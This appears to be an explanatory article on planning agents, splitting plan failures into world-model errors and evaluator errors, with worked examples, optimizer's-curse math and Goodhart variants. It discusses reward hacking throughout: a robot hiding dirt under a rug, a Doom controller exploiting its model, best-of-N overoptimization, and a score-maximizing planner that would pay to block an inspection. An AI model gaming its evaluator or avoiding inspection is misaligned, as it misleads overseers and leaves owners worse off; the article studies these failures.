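# Fooling oneself versus fooling the evaluator in planning agents

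## Planners, world models and evaluators

A planning agent, or planner, is a system that predicts the results of several courses of action and carries out the one with the best predicted score. One household robot plans a route through a locked door because its map shows the door as open. Another sweeps dirt under a rug, out of the inspection camera's view, and gets a perfect score for a clean floor.

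Both plans are bad, but for different reasons. The robot at the door had an inaccurate model of the house, so its plan earned less reward than it had predicted. The robot with the rug had an accurate model and earned the full reward it had predicted, but the floor was still dirty. The dirt example goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a hypothetical office robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes and might therefore cover them with material it cannot see through.

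The *world model* is what the planner itself uses to predict the results of its actions, and it is usually learned. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or approves the planner's plans or their results. It can be a person, a trained network or a program that checks for danger.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the other terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that receives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen.

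The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's location, its battery charge, which rooms are dirty and which doors are locked. A real robot rarely has access to the full state, so it must infer the rest from observations such as camera images. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a given state, such as driving into the bedroom or starting the vacuum. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *reward* is the number the robot receives after acting.

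The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. If γ is 0.9 and each room takes one step to clean, cleaning the kitchen, then the bedroom, then the attic gives a total of 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. The reverse order gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23, so the robot should start in the kitchen. Both orders total 6 when γ is 1, and only the next reward counts when γ is 0.

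*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, treats a discount factor of γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at the next step. The agent then expects to continue for about 1/(1 − γ) steps, its *effective horizon*, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about two seconds, so the robot would give practically no weight to its battery running flat in an hour.

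A *value function* gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows its policy. Once the kitchen is clean, the house has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 under the kitchen-first policy. The value of the untouched house is the reward for cleaning the kitchen plus the discounted value of the next state, so it is 3 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 5.61. Many learning methods use this relation to correct the agent's estimate for one state, based on the reward that followed and its estimate for the next state. Reward and value often differ. Driving to the charger earns nothing, but a fully charged robot in a dirty house is in a state of high value.

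### How a planner scores its candidates

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Feeding the predicted state back in with another action gives the step after that, and repeating this produces a *rollout*, a simulated course of events.

The simulation does not have to look like the world. MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in Go and chess, predicts rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing an image of the board. Some recent robot models instead generate video of what would follow from a given sequence of movements, but realistic video does not guarantee a useful model. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a gripper reaching for a cube, where a slight change in the approach decides whether it grasps the cube, misses it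 or pushes it away. If a model generates much the same convincing video for all three movements, a planner cannot use it to choose among them.

With a world model in hand, the cleaning robot can plan as follows:

1. It generates candidate plans, for example "kitchen, bedroom, attic" and "charger, kitchen, bedroom".
2. It rolls each candidate forward through the world model for a fixed number of steps.
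3. It adds up the predicted rewards, discounted, and usually adds the estimated value of the state in which the rollout stops. The sum is the plan's predicted score.
4. It carries out the first action of the best-scoring plan, observes what happened, and starts again from the new state.

The value estimate in the third step compensates for the rollout's short horizon. Without it, a three-step plan that ends with an empty battery could score the same as one that ends at the charger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) names TD-MPC2 as a planner that estimates value beyond its planning horizon in this way.

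Trying every plan is seldom possible. Five available actions over ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences, and a robot arm's movements vary continuously. The simplest remedy is to try random sequences and keep the best. Many robot planners use a refinement called the cross-entropy method, which *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes step by step. The planner samples action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those that score best, fits a new distribution to them and samples again. After the last round it executes the average of the best candidates, a plan it has never scored. Zhang and Li ran their planners with 5 rounds of 64 samples (320 candidates) and with 30 rounds of 300 (9,000 candidates). A planner's *search budget* is the number of candidates it compares or the time it spends refining them.

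Some planners score plans without summing rewards. The planners that Zhang and Li examined receive an image of the goal and score each candidate plan by how close its predicted end state is to that image in the model's internal representation. *Semantic World Models* (2025) queries the model about a plan's predicted outcome, such as whether the gripper is touching the block, and scores the plan by the probability the model assigns to the desired answers.

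Replanning after each action matters because no forecast is perfect. The robot at the locked door can mark the door as locked and look for another way round. But replanning does not recover everything a planner loses by considering only fixed sequences of actions. The 2024 overview gives a small example where the best fixed sequence earns 20, while an agent that plans on being able to look around after its first step earns 30.

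### Model-based and model-free agents

A *model-based* reinforcement learning agent learns a world model and uses it to choose or improve its behaviour. A *model-free* agent learns a policy or a value function directly from the rewards it has received, and acts without simulating anything. A model-free cleaning robot may have learned to head for the kitchen because doing so has often led to reward, but it has no explicit way to predict how a locked kitchen door would affect what happens later.

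Zidan and colleagues' survey explains that model-based agents typically need fewer real-world trials and can in principle keep their knowledge of how the world works when the goal changes. But they can suffer from what the survey calls model bias. Long rollouts can drift away from reality, and an agent that optimises against them may exploit the model's errors. Model-free agents avoid this failure because they make no explicit multi-step predictions, but they can still fool the evaluator. A model-free robot that once happened to push dirt under the rug and received a reward for it would tend to do so again, without forecasting anything.

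The boundary between the two families is blurred. Dreamer, a series of agents, learns a world model and then trains a policy on imagined rollouts, which counts as planning under some definitions but not others. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, cited in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), apply the word to any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy, which includes Dreamer. Under a narrower definition, a planner compares candidate plans at decision time, as TD-MPC2 does.

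### Who or what does the scoring

The cleaning example took the rewards as given. A video game does supply them, because the score is part of the program, but a house has no built-in score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that it is unclear how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. Recognising a clean table is much easier. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that outcomes in general are easier to recognise than to specify. This is why so many systems rely on an evaluator's judgment instead of a written formula. How reliable that judgment is depends a good deal on the information the evaluator has.

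A *human overseer* can judge the plan, its result, or a record of the result. An overseer who reads the plan beforehand can stop it, but has to work out what it would lead to. One who walks through the house afterwards judges the actual result, but may see only the parts in plain view, and any damage is already done. One who gets only a record, such as camera footage or the robot's own report, can't take into account anything the record leaves out. Records are quick to review, though, and they scale. Christiano and colleagues used them throughout. Their contractors watched clips one to two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds.

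A *reward predictor*, also called a reward model, is a network trained on human judgments or past rewards to estimate how good an outcome is. Developers use one because training an agent takes far more judgments than people can supply. Its input consists only of recorded observations and actions, so dirt that the sensors miss cannot lower its estimate. A planner may also apply the predictor to its rollouts before acting, in which case the predictor evaluates the world model's forecast rather than the actual result. Usage varies, and Zidan and colleagues list the reward predictor as a component of the world model because a planner has to forecast its rewards as well as its surroundings.

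Christiano and colleagues train a reward predictor from human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discard it. The predictor is a network that assigns a number to every moment of each clip and adds up the numbers. The method uses the two totals to predict the person's choice, with the probability of preferring clip 1 given by exp(total 1) / (exp(total 1) + exp(total 2)). Equal totals give even odds, and a lead of one point gives a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. At the same time, the agent trains on the predictor's current output, and its newest behaviour supplies more clips to compare. About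 an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward function. Comparisons determine only the relative value of outcomes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary, and its training procedure resets that scale at regular intervals.

A *safety checker* accepts or rejects a plan before the agent carries it out, so it can evaluate the plan, and often a forecast of the consequences, but not the actual result. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes similar robot systems, in which a policy proposes several action sequences, a world model predicts their outcomes, and the system scores or verifies those outcomes before the robot moves. One of these systems, World-in-World, also revises the plans at this stage. A checker that uses the planner's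 own world model will accept a route through a locked door if the model shows the door as open. The checker is also limited by its criteria. For example, a rule against collisions doesn't prevent a robot from hiding dirt under a rug.

### Language-model agents

A language model that drafts a piece of work, tests it and revises it fits the same scheme, though less neatly. Each draft is a candidate plan. The model's predictions about what the draft will do, whether or not it writes them out, serve as its world model. When it revises, the model proposes a new candidate based on what went wrong. The parts can also be separate systems. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a tree search in which models trained on images and text propose steps and estimate their value, while a video-generation model predicts their results.

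An agent's written deliberation does not reliably show how it chooses its actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies language agents that do household tasks described in text. In one example, an agent looking for a bar of soap considers searching the sink basins, writes that it will check the countertop first, and then examines a sink basin. The study's grading instructions include separate labels for actions the agent had considered but already replaced with another option, as in this example, and for actions that match none of the options it considered. Such an agent is a planner only to the extent that its comparison of options determines what it does.

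Language-model agents differ most from the cleaning robot in how they can test their work. A programming agent can run its draft in an isolated copy of the system and observe the outcome, so it has less need of a forecast. This works for code, which the agent can undo and rerun, but not for an email to a customer. The tests may also be the evaluator. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists executable code tests, correct mathematical answers and successful task completion among the rewards used to train reasoning models. Such tests check the actual result, but only on the cases the test writers included. An agent that can run the tests that will grade it has little need to predict its score, because it can check the score before submitting its work.

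## How to tell the two errors apart

The robot at the locked door and the robot with the rug both carried out a plan that turned out worse than it had looked. Three numbers are enough to locate the mistake in each case. The *predicted score*, P, is the score the planner expects the evaluator to give a plan. The *awarded score*, A, is the score the evaluator gives it. The *true worth*, W, is how good the plan is by the standard of the people the evaluator stands in for, such as the owner of the house.

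### One shortfall, two terms

A plan falls short of its promise by P − W. Subtracting A and adding it back splits the shortfall in two:

P − W = (P − A) + (A − W)

The first term is the planner's error in predicting its own score, and the second is the evaluator's error in scoring the plan.

The equation holds for any three numbers because A cancels out, so it doesn't show how large either term is or what caused it. The two terms can also offset each other. If a robot expects 5 points for a plan worth 5 and an overseer awards 8, the total shortfall is zero, although the planner was off by −3 and the evaluator by +3. The subtraction makes sense only if all three numbers are on the same scale. A learned reward predictor's scale is arbitrary, so developers would first have to match it to scores that people gave for the same results.

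*Model exploitation* means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will do well. *Evaluator exploitation* means choosing a plan because the evaluator wrongly gives it a high score, and reward hacking is its best-known form. In both cases, the error must cause the choice. If a robot overrates its best plan by one point but would have chosen it without the error, that is a mistake but not exploitation.

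*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, makes a similar distinction. V is what people truly value, T is the formal target that designers give an AI in the hope that it matches V, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns, U converges on T. But T is a definition, so learning more about it doesn't close the gap between T and V.

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop" as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out exactly what T implies it should do, which is to feed people heroin. The shouting no longer changes its behaviour, because it has nothing left to learn about T from it.

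U, T and V correspond only roughly to P, A and W, because Arbital's letters stand for whole standards of value, while P, A and W are scores for a single plan. A robot with a perfect model of the scoring rule can still mispredict its score if a door is unexpectedly locked. The awarded score also reflects mistakes that a formal target would not, such as a tired overseer misreading the scoring rule.

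### Three plans for one house

Suppose the cleaning robot has three candidate plans, scored out of 10.

| Plan | P | A | W | P − A | A − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean the rooms by the usual route | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Take a shortcut through the locked door | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3. Sweep the dirt under the rug | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Plans 2 and 3 have the same total shortfall of 7 points. The robot picks plan 2 because it has the highest predicted score, finds the door locked and scores 2. It then marks the door as locked on its map, which lowers plan 2's predicted score to 2. Plan 3 now has the highest predicted score, 8, and the robot carries it out and scores 8. The robot's score has risen from 2 to 8 and its prediction error has fallen to zero, but the owner's result has dropped from 2 to 1. The robot has never tried plan 1, the best of the three for the owner.

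The example proves only that this can happen. If the rug plan had left the owner with a result worth 4, correcting the map would have helped both of them.

Suppose the owner fixes the evaluator instead, by having the inspector lift the rug. If the robot knows about the new inspection but still has the wrong map, it goes back to plan 2 and the owner gets 2. The robot chooses plan 1, which gives the owner 7, only if the owner fixes both the map and the inspection.

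If nobody tells the robot about the inspection, it still predicts 8 for plan 3 but receives 1. The repair has moved the 7-point error from the evaluator's term to the planner's. That is progress because the robot can learn from a score lower than it predicted, which it could not do from an inflated one.

### Surprise, incentives and data

In practice, nobody starts with all three numbers. Three tests help assign a failure to the right term: who is surprised, who has a reason to fix the error, and which data reveal it.

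Decision analysts call the difference between an option's actual value and its earlier estimate "postdecision surprise", as the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. The planner's surprise is A − P, so the locked door produces a large negative surprise and the rug produces none. In the rug case, the owner is surprised instead, but only if someone looks underneath.

A single surprise can also be bad luck. Even if the robot has correctly allowed for the door being locked one day in ten, it will do worse on that day than the average it predicted. The test therefore works best over many plans. A lack of surprise is even harder to interpret, because plans 1 and 3 both score exactly as the robot predicted.

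The second test is to ask who would gain from a correction. The robot earns 2 with the wrong map and 8 with the right one, so it would gain 6 points from a correct map. Once the map is right, an inspection under the rug would lower the robot's score from 8 to 7 and raise the owner's result from 1 to 7. A planner that aims for the highest score would spend effort on better maps but give up as much as a point to prevent the inspection. The owner should be willing to give up as much as 6 points to have it. This assumes that the robot wants the score for its own sake. A robot that wanted a clean floor, and treated the score as evidence about the floor, would welcome the inspection. These two motives are harder to distinguish in planners that contain their own evaluator.

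The data test is the most useful in practice. A developer can estimate P − A from the planner's own log, which records each plan's predicted and awarded scores. To estimate A − W, someone has to measure the result independently of the evaluator.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a gap of this kind. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system scored them on a small selection set of test items, which is the evaluator here. The system kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also measured the instructions' accuracy on 600 held-out items that the loop never used, and that accuracy is an estimate of their true worth.

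In the preregistered runs, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Someone who read only the loop's own log would have taken the whole score as real. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But held-out items come from the same benchmark, so a systematic error in its answer key would inflate both scores.

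The same study shows why we need to identify the evaluator before attributing an error to it. If the developers treat the selection score as the grade, the 13 to 20 points are the evaluator's error. If they treat it as a forecast of the system's result in a later exam, the score is P, the exam result is A, and the same points are the planner's error.

### Why this is not a line between facts and values

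Both the planner and the evaluator can get the facts wrong, so the two errors can't be told apart by attributing factual mistakes to the planner and mistaken values to the evaluator. The inspector who gives a perfect score when the dirt is under the rug may want exactly what the owner wants, but falsely believes that the floor is clean. That false belief accounts for the whole 7-point evaluator error.

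A planner can also be wrong about values. Suppose the robot rearranges the kitchen drawers, expecting a high score, and the owner hates it. The robot predicted the physical result correctly and misjudged only the owner's taste. That mistake still counts toward P − A, because the robot expected more points than it received.

The same false belief can fall into either term, depending on when the evaluator scores the plan. If the inspector scores the shortcut after the robot has failed to get through the door, plan 2's scores are 9, 2 and 2, and the error is the planner's. If a safety checker instead scores the plan in advance using the robot's faulty map, the scores are 9, 9 and 2, and the 7-point error is the evaluator's. The robot then predicts its score correctly, even though it is still wrong about the door. The two terms therefore show who gave the wrong number, but finding out why it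 was wrong takes further investigation.

Developers therefore cannot fix every evaluator error by teaching the evaluator better values. That can help when the evaluator sees everything and applies the wrong standard, but an evaluator with the right values and poor information needs a better view of the result.

### The optimizer's curse

Planners pick the plan with the highest score, and a score can be high because the plan is good or because it is overrated. If planners chose at random, neither error would matter much, because overrated and underrated plans would roughly balance out.

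Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and worked out its consequences for business decisions. In their simplest case, a decision maker compares three options that are all worth zero. The error in each estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is unbiased and as likely to be too high as too low. Yet the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks it should expect the option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. If several bidders make unbiased guesses at an item's value, the winner probably guessed too high.

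The more options a planner compares, the larger the highest error becomes. The methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give an expected maximum of about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) for N options. If errors were independent, the two search budgets that Zhang and Li used, 320 and 9,000 candidates, would give expected maximum errors of about 2.9 and 3.8 standard deviations, so searching 28 times as many candidates would increase the expected maximum by only about a third. But many candidates are slight variations on one another and share their errors, so the effective number of candidates is smaller.

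The optimizer's curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation of a choice among three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average (the original paper printed 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

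The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may be choosing well even if that estimate is inflated. In the case with a 73% success rate, picking the highest estimate is far better than picking at random, which would succeed a third of the time.

The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. A robot's noisy estimates might be those for rooms it has rarely visited.

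### What a search selects for

Rearranging the identity shows how the curse applies to both errors at once:

P = W + (A − W) + (P − A)

A search for the highest P favours good plans, plans the evaluator overrates and plans the planner overrates. P alone is not enough to tell which of these a given plan is.

If the three parts vary independently across the candidate plans and follow normal distributions, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose true worth has a standard deviation of 2, the evaluator's error 1 and the planner's error 2. The variances add up to 9, so P has a standard deviation of 3, and the best of 100 candidates should beat the average by about 7.5 points. About 3.3 points of that lead come from true worth, 3.3 from the planner's error and 0.8 from the evaluator's error.

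With a perfect world model, the expected lead falls to 5.6 points: 4.5 of true worth and 1.1 of evaluator error. The chosen plan contains more evaluator error than before, but the owner is still better off. In the three-plan example, correcting the world model made the owner worse off. The nature of the evaluator's biggest errors largely determines which case is the better guide to increasingly capable planners.

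Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied this with one of the simplest planners, known as best-of-N. A language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them all, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Because the system sees the awarded scores before it chooses, P equals A and only the evaluator's error is left. The analysis assumes that true worth has an upper limit and that the evaluator adds an independent error to it. What happens as N grows then depends on how common extreme errors are:

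- With normal errors, the expected worth of the chosen answer keeps rising towards the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, which produce somewhat more extreme values, it rises and then levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often, it eventually falls back to the worth of an answer picked at random.

A very high score can come from an excellent answer or from a huge error. When huge errors are common enough, even an excellent answer makes an extreme score only slightly more likely, so the score gives almost no information about the answer's quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, for some power-law errors with heavier tails than the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring options.

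Picking the highest-scored answer can be worse than picking at random if the evaluator's errors vary most for bad answers. The highest scores then come mainly from bad answers, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulated case of this kind, Gui and colleagues' evaluator still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it could have passed a standard benchmark. Such benchmarks average over all answers, but with 64 candidates, about half of the selected answers have scores in the top 1%.

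Such failures were rare on real answers from several tasks and reward models, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate controlled test, one reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. The share of correct answers was highest with 4 candidates and about 6 percentage points lower with 256. Gui and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct to detect these failures, because the scores alone were not enough.

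### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommend treating every estimate as uncertain and combining it with a prior, meaning what the decision maker believed about such options before making the estimate. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

m + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

where m is the average true value of options of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction pulls it to the average.

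Suppose the robot's routes have an average value of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot estimates 9 for a route through a part of the house it hardly knows, with an error of 2, and 7 for a familiar route, with an error of 0.5. The corrected estimates are 5.8 and 6.6, so the robot should take the familiar route. If both estimates were equally noisy, the correction would lower both estimates without changing the robot's choice.

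Hu and Tang found that a correction of this kind made the estimates more accurate. With 16 test items, the uncorrected estimate of the winning instructions' advantage over the others in their round was about 5 points too high on average. The corrected estimate was within 0.6 points of the held-out result. But rules that used corrected estimates to decide which changes to keep did not beat keeping whatever scored better, at least over complete runs.

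The correction depends on the prior and on knowing how noisy each estimate is. If the robot wrongly believes that its error for the unfamiliar route is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 8.2 and that route ranks first again. Arbital points out that a wide enough search will tend to find cases like this, where the prior or the assumed noise is wrong. The original problem then recurs in the correction, because the planner now selects plans whose uncertainty it has underestimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) likewise says that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior for selected results. The prior also matters most where there is the least evidence to check it, and the *AISC team report* observes that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the ones for which designers have plenty of data.

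*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, suggests that Bayesian reasoning easily solves the simplest form of the problem, where the error is just noise. Demski withdrew this claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true, and an agent that is a small part of a complicated world can't count on that. Without this assumption, the agent's estimates can stay too high however much it learns.

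Demski thinks an agent can handle noise better through calibration, which means checking past estimates against results and adjusting for any consistent bias. However, calibration gives little protection against extreme cases the agent has rarely met. It also works much better against fooling oneself than against fooling the evaluator. A planner can compare its predictions with its awarded scores every day, but it cannot calibrate those scores against true worth unless someone supplies measurements of true worth.

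Making the planner uncertain about which standard is right does not necessarily help either. One example in the discussion below Demski's post is an AI that gives a 50% probability to a standard that counts paperclips and 50% to one that counts staples. If an object that serves as both takes a lot of resources to make, the AI gets the highest expected score by producing only whichever of the two takes fewer resources, so it makes nothing that the other standard counts. According to one reply, the losses would be limited if the true standard heavily penalised such neglect, because the AI would then have a strong reason to avoid it. But the designers would need to know that the true standard includes this penalty and build it in.

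### Where Goodhart's law fits

Much of the writing on these problems refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers any stand-in for a goal, and a planner relies on two. The planner's predicted score stands in for the awarded score, which stands in for true worth.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, three of which can occur in either term.

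*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse applied to a measure. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measurement also selects for noise. The noise could come from the robot's imprecise forecasts or from an overseer who is more generous on some days than others. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search leads to unusual situations where the normal relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A world model trained on slow driving may fail to predict that the robot will skid at full speed, which is a planner's error. A reward predictor trained on ordinary rooms may give its highest score to a room from which the robot has removed all the furniture, which is an evaluator's error.

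*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. Suppose the owner always turns off the kitchen light after cleaning. A robot that has learned only this correlation might switch off the light and expect a clean kitchen. It would have fooled itself, and the inspector would give it a lower score than it predicted. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, it fools the evaluator instead. Clean floors normally cause clean-looking camera footage, but the robot has produced the footage without a clean floor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

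*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with its own goals, so it fits the evaluator's term better than the planner's. A world model has no goals, and a planner that exploits errors in its own model only hurts its own score. An outside adversary can still cause errors in the planner's term, for example by hanging a false "open" sign on the locked door. In the evaluator's term, the planner can be the adversary, because it gains from the evaluator's mistakes and may know how the evaluator works.

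Arbital stresses that an agent that neutrally looks for the highest score will tend to find plans that the evaluator overrates, without intending any deception. A planner that understands the evaluator can also create new errors, for instance by putting dirt where it knows the inspector never looks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and cautioned that the patterns it had measured might not hold once models could.

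## When a planner is misled by its own world model

A world model that gets one prediction in eight wrong may still forecast most plans reasonably well. But a planner carries out only the plan with the highest predicted score, and that plan may rank first only because the model is wrong about it.

Experiments in simulated mazes show how a world model can mislead its planner. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained each world model on 500 recorded moves. In 10-by-10 mazes, the models predicted 87.6% of moves correctly on average, and their errors tended to occur where there were few recordings.

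An error in the world model can make a route look better or worse than it is. The planner takes a longer route if the model shows a wall where there is none, and finds a false shortcut if the model leaves out a real one. In one of *RENEW*'s examples, a rollout that passes through a wall reaches the goal in 3 steps, while the route that is actually possible takes 7. A planner looking for the fastest route picks the shortcut, hits the wall and gets less reward than it predicted.

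When the planner hits a wall that its model lacks, the collision provides new data that corrects the model, at least at that spot. The new best plan may run through another wall missing from the model, so it can take several collisions before the planner's predictions come true.

When a planner's world model contains a wall that doesn't exist, the error tends to last longer than when the model contains a shortcut that doesn't exist. The planner never tries to pass through the false wall, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. A planner whose predictions all come true may still be missing the best route.

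Sometimes new data is unavailable or too expensive to collect. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings, for example, never finds out that its plan would hit a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along.

Their own repair needs no new experience. A judge picks the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and the model learns from many such choices. With 1,600 of these labels, accuracy in the 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, although the labels came from a program that knew the true mazes, not from people. With human judges, the choice of question would matter a great deal. Someone asked which rollout does the task better might prefer one that goes through a wall, because it arrives sooner, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

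### The Doom experiment

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could then stand in for the game while they trained a small controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters, using an evolutionary method that favoured the controllers that survived longest. They ran the controller in the real game only after this training.

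In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually steers into situations unlike the recorded ones, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, which made the tricks easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

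Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to make these tricks harder. Their network predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the imitation samples from that range. At a low temperature, the imitation nearly always produces the most likely next image. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 rounds of the real game.

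| Temperature | Score in the model (P) | Score in the real game (A) | P − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard had scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the model but no better than random play in the real game. Someone choosing a temperature by predicted score would have picked 0.10, which had the worst real result of the five.

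The 0.10 setting is an odd example of exploitation, though, because the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the scores gave the search no basis for choosing among them. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case because the controller's own movements caused the model to wrongly predict that the fireballs would disappear.

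At a temperature of 1.15, the imitation was harder than the real game, and the controller did better than predicted. But finding that setting took tests in the real game. Too much randomness also hurts. At 1.30, the controller scored lower but more consistently, with a standard deviation of 139 time steps instead of 556. The real score came directly from the game, so no learned evaluator could have inflated it. The whole gap between predicted and real scores in the table is therefore the planner's error.

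For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeating a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains in the improved model. In Doom, one round was enough.

### Compounding error

Because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next, errors build up. If the 87.6% accuracy in the mazes applied independently to every move, a ten-step rollout would be entirely correct only about 27% of the time. At 97.2% accuracy, it would be entirely correct about 75% of the time.

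In practice, one wrong prediction makes the next more likely to be wrong. The model may then have to predict what follows from an impossible state, such as standing inside a wall, which is unlike anything in its training data. Longer rollouts also give a search more errors to find.

*HaM-World* (2026), a study of a planner for simulated control tasks, measured the effect by changing only how many steps the planner looked ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual 6 steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. On the fourth task, Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, 20 steps beat the usual setting.

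The planner replanned after every action, which corrects the starting point of each rollout. But errors later in the rollout can still change which first action looks best.

The right planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and sets its horizon accordingly. It learned more efficiently than the agents it was compared with. A cleaning robot built this way could plan far ahead in a familiar kitchen but only a few steps ahead in an unfamiliar cellar.

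### Why less data calls for shorter plans

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead than its task requires. In their analysis, the task fixes the discount factor used to measure the agent's performance, but the planner can use a lower one to choose its actions.

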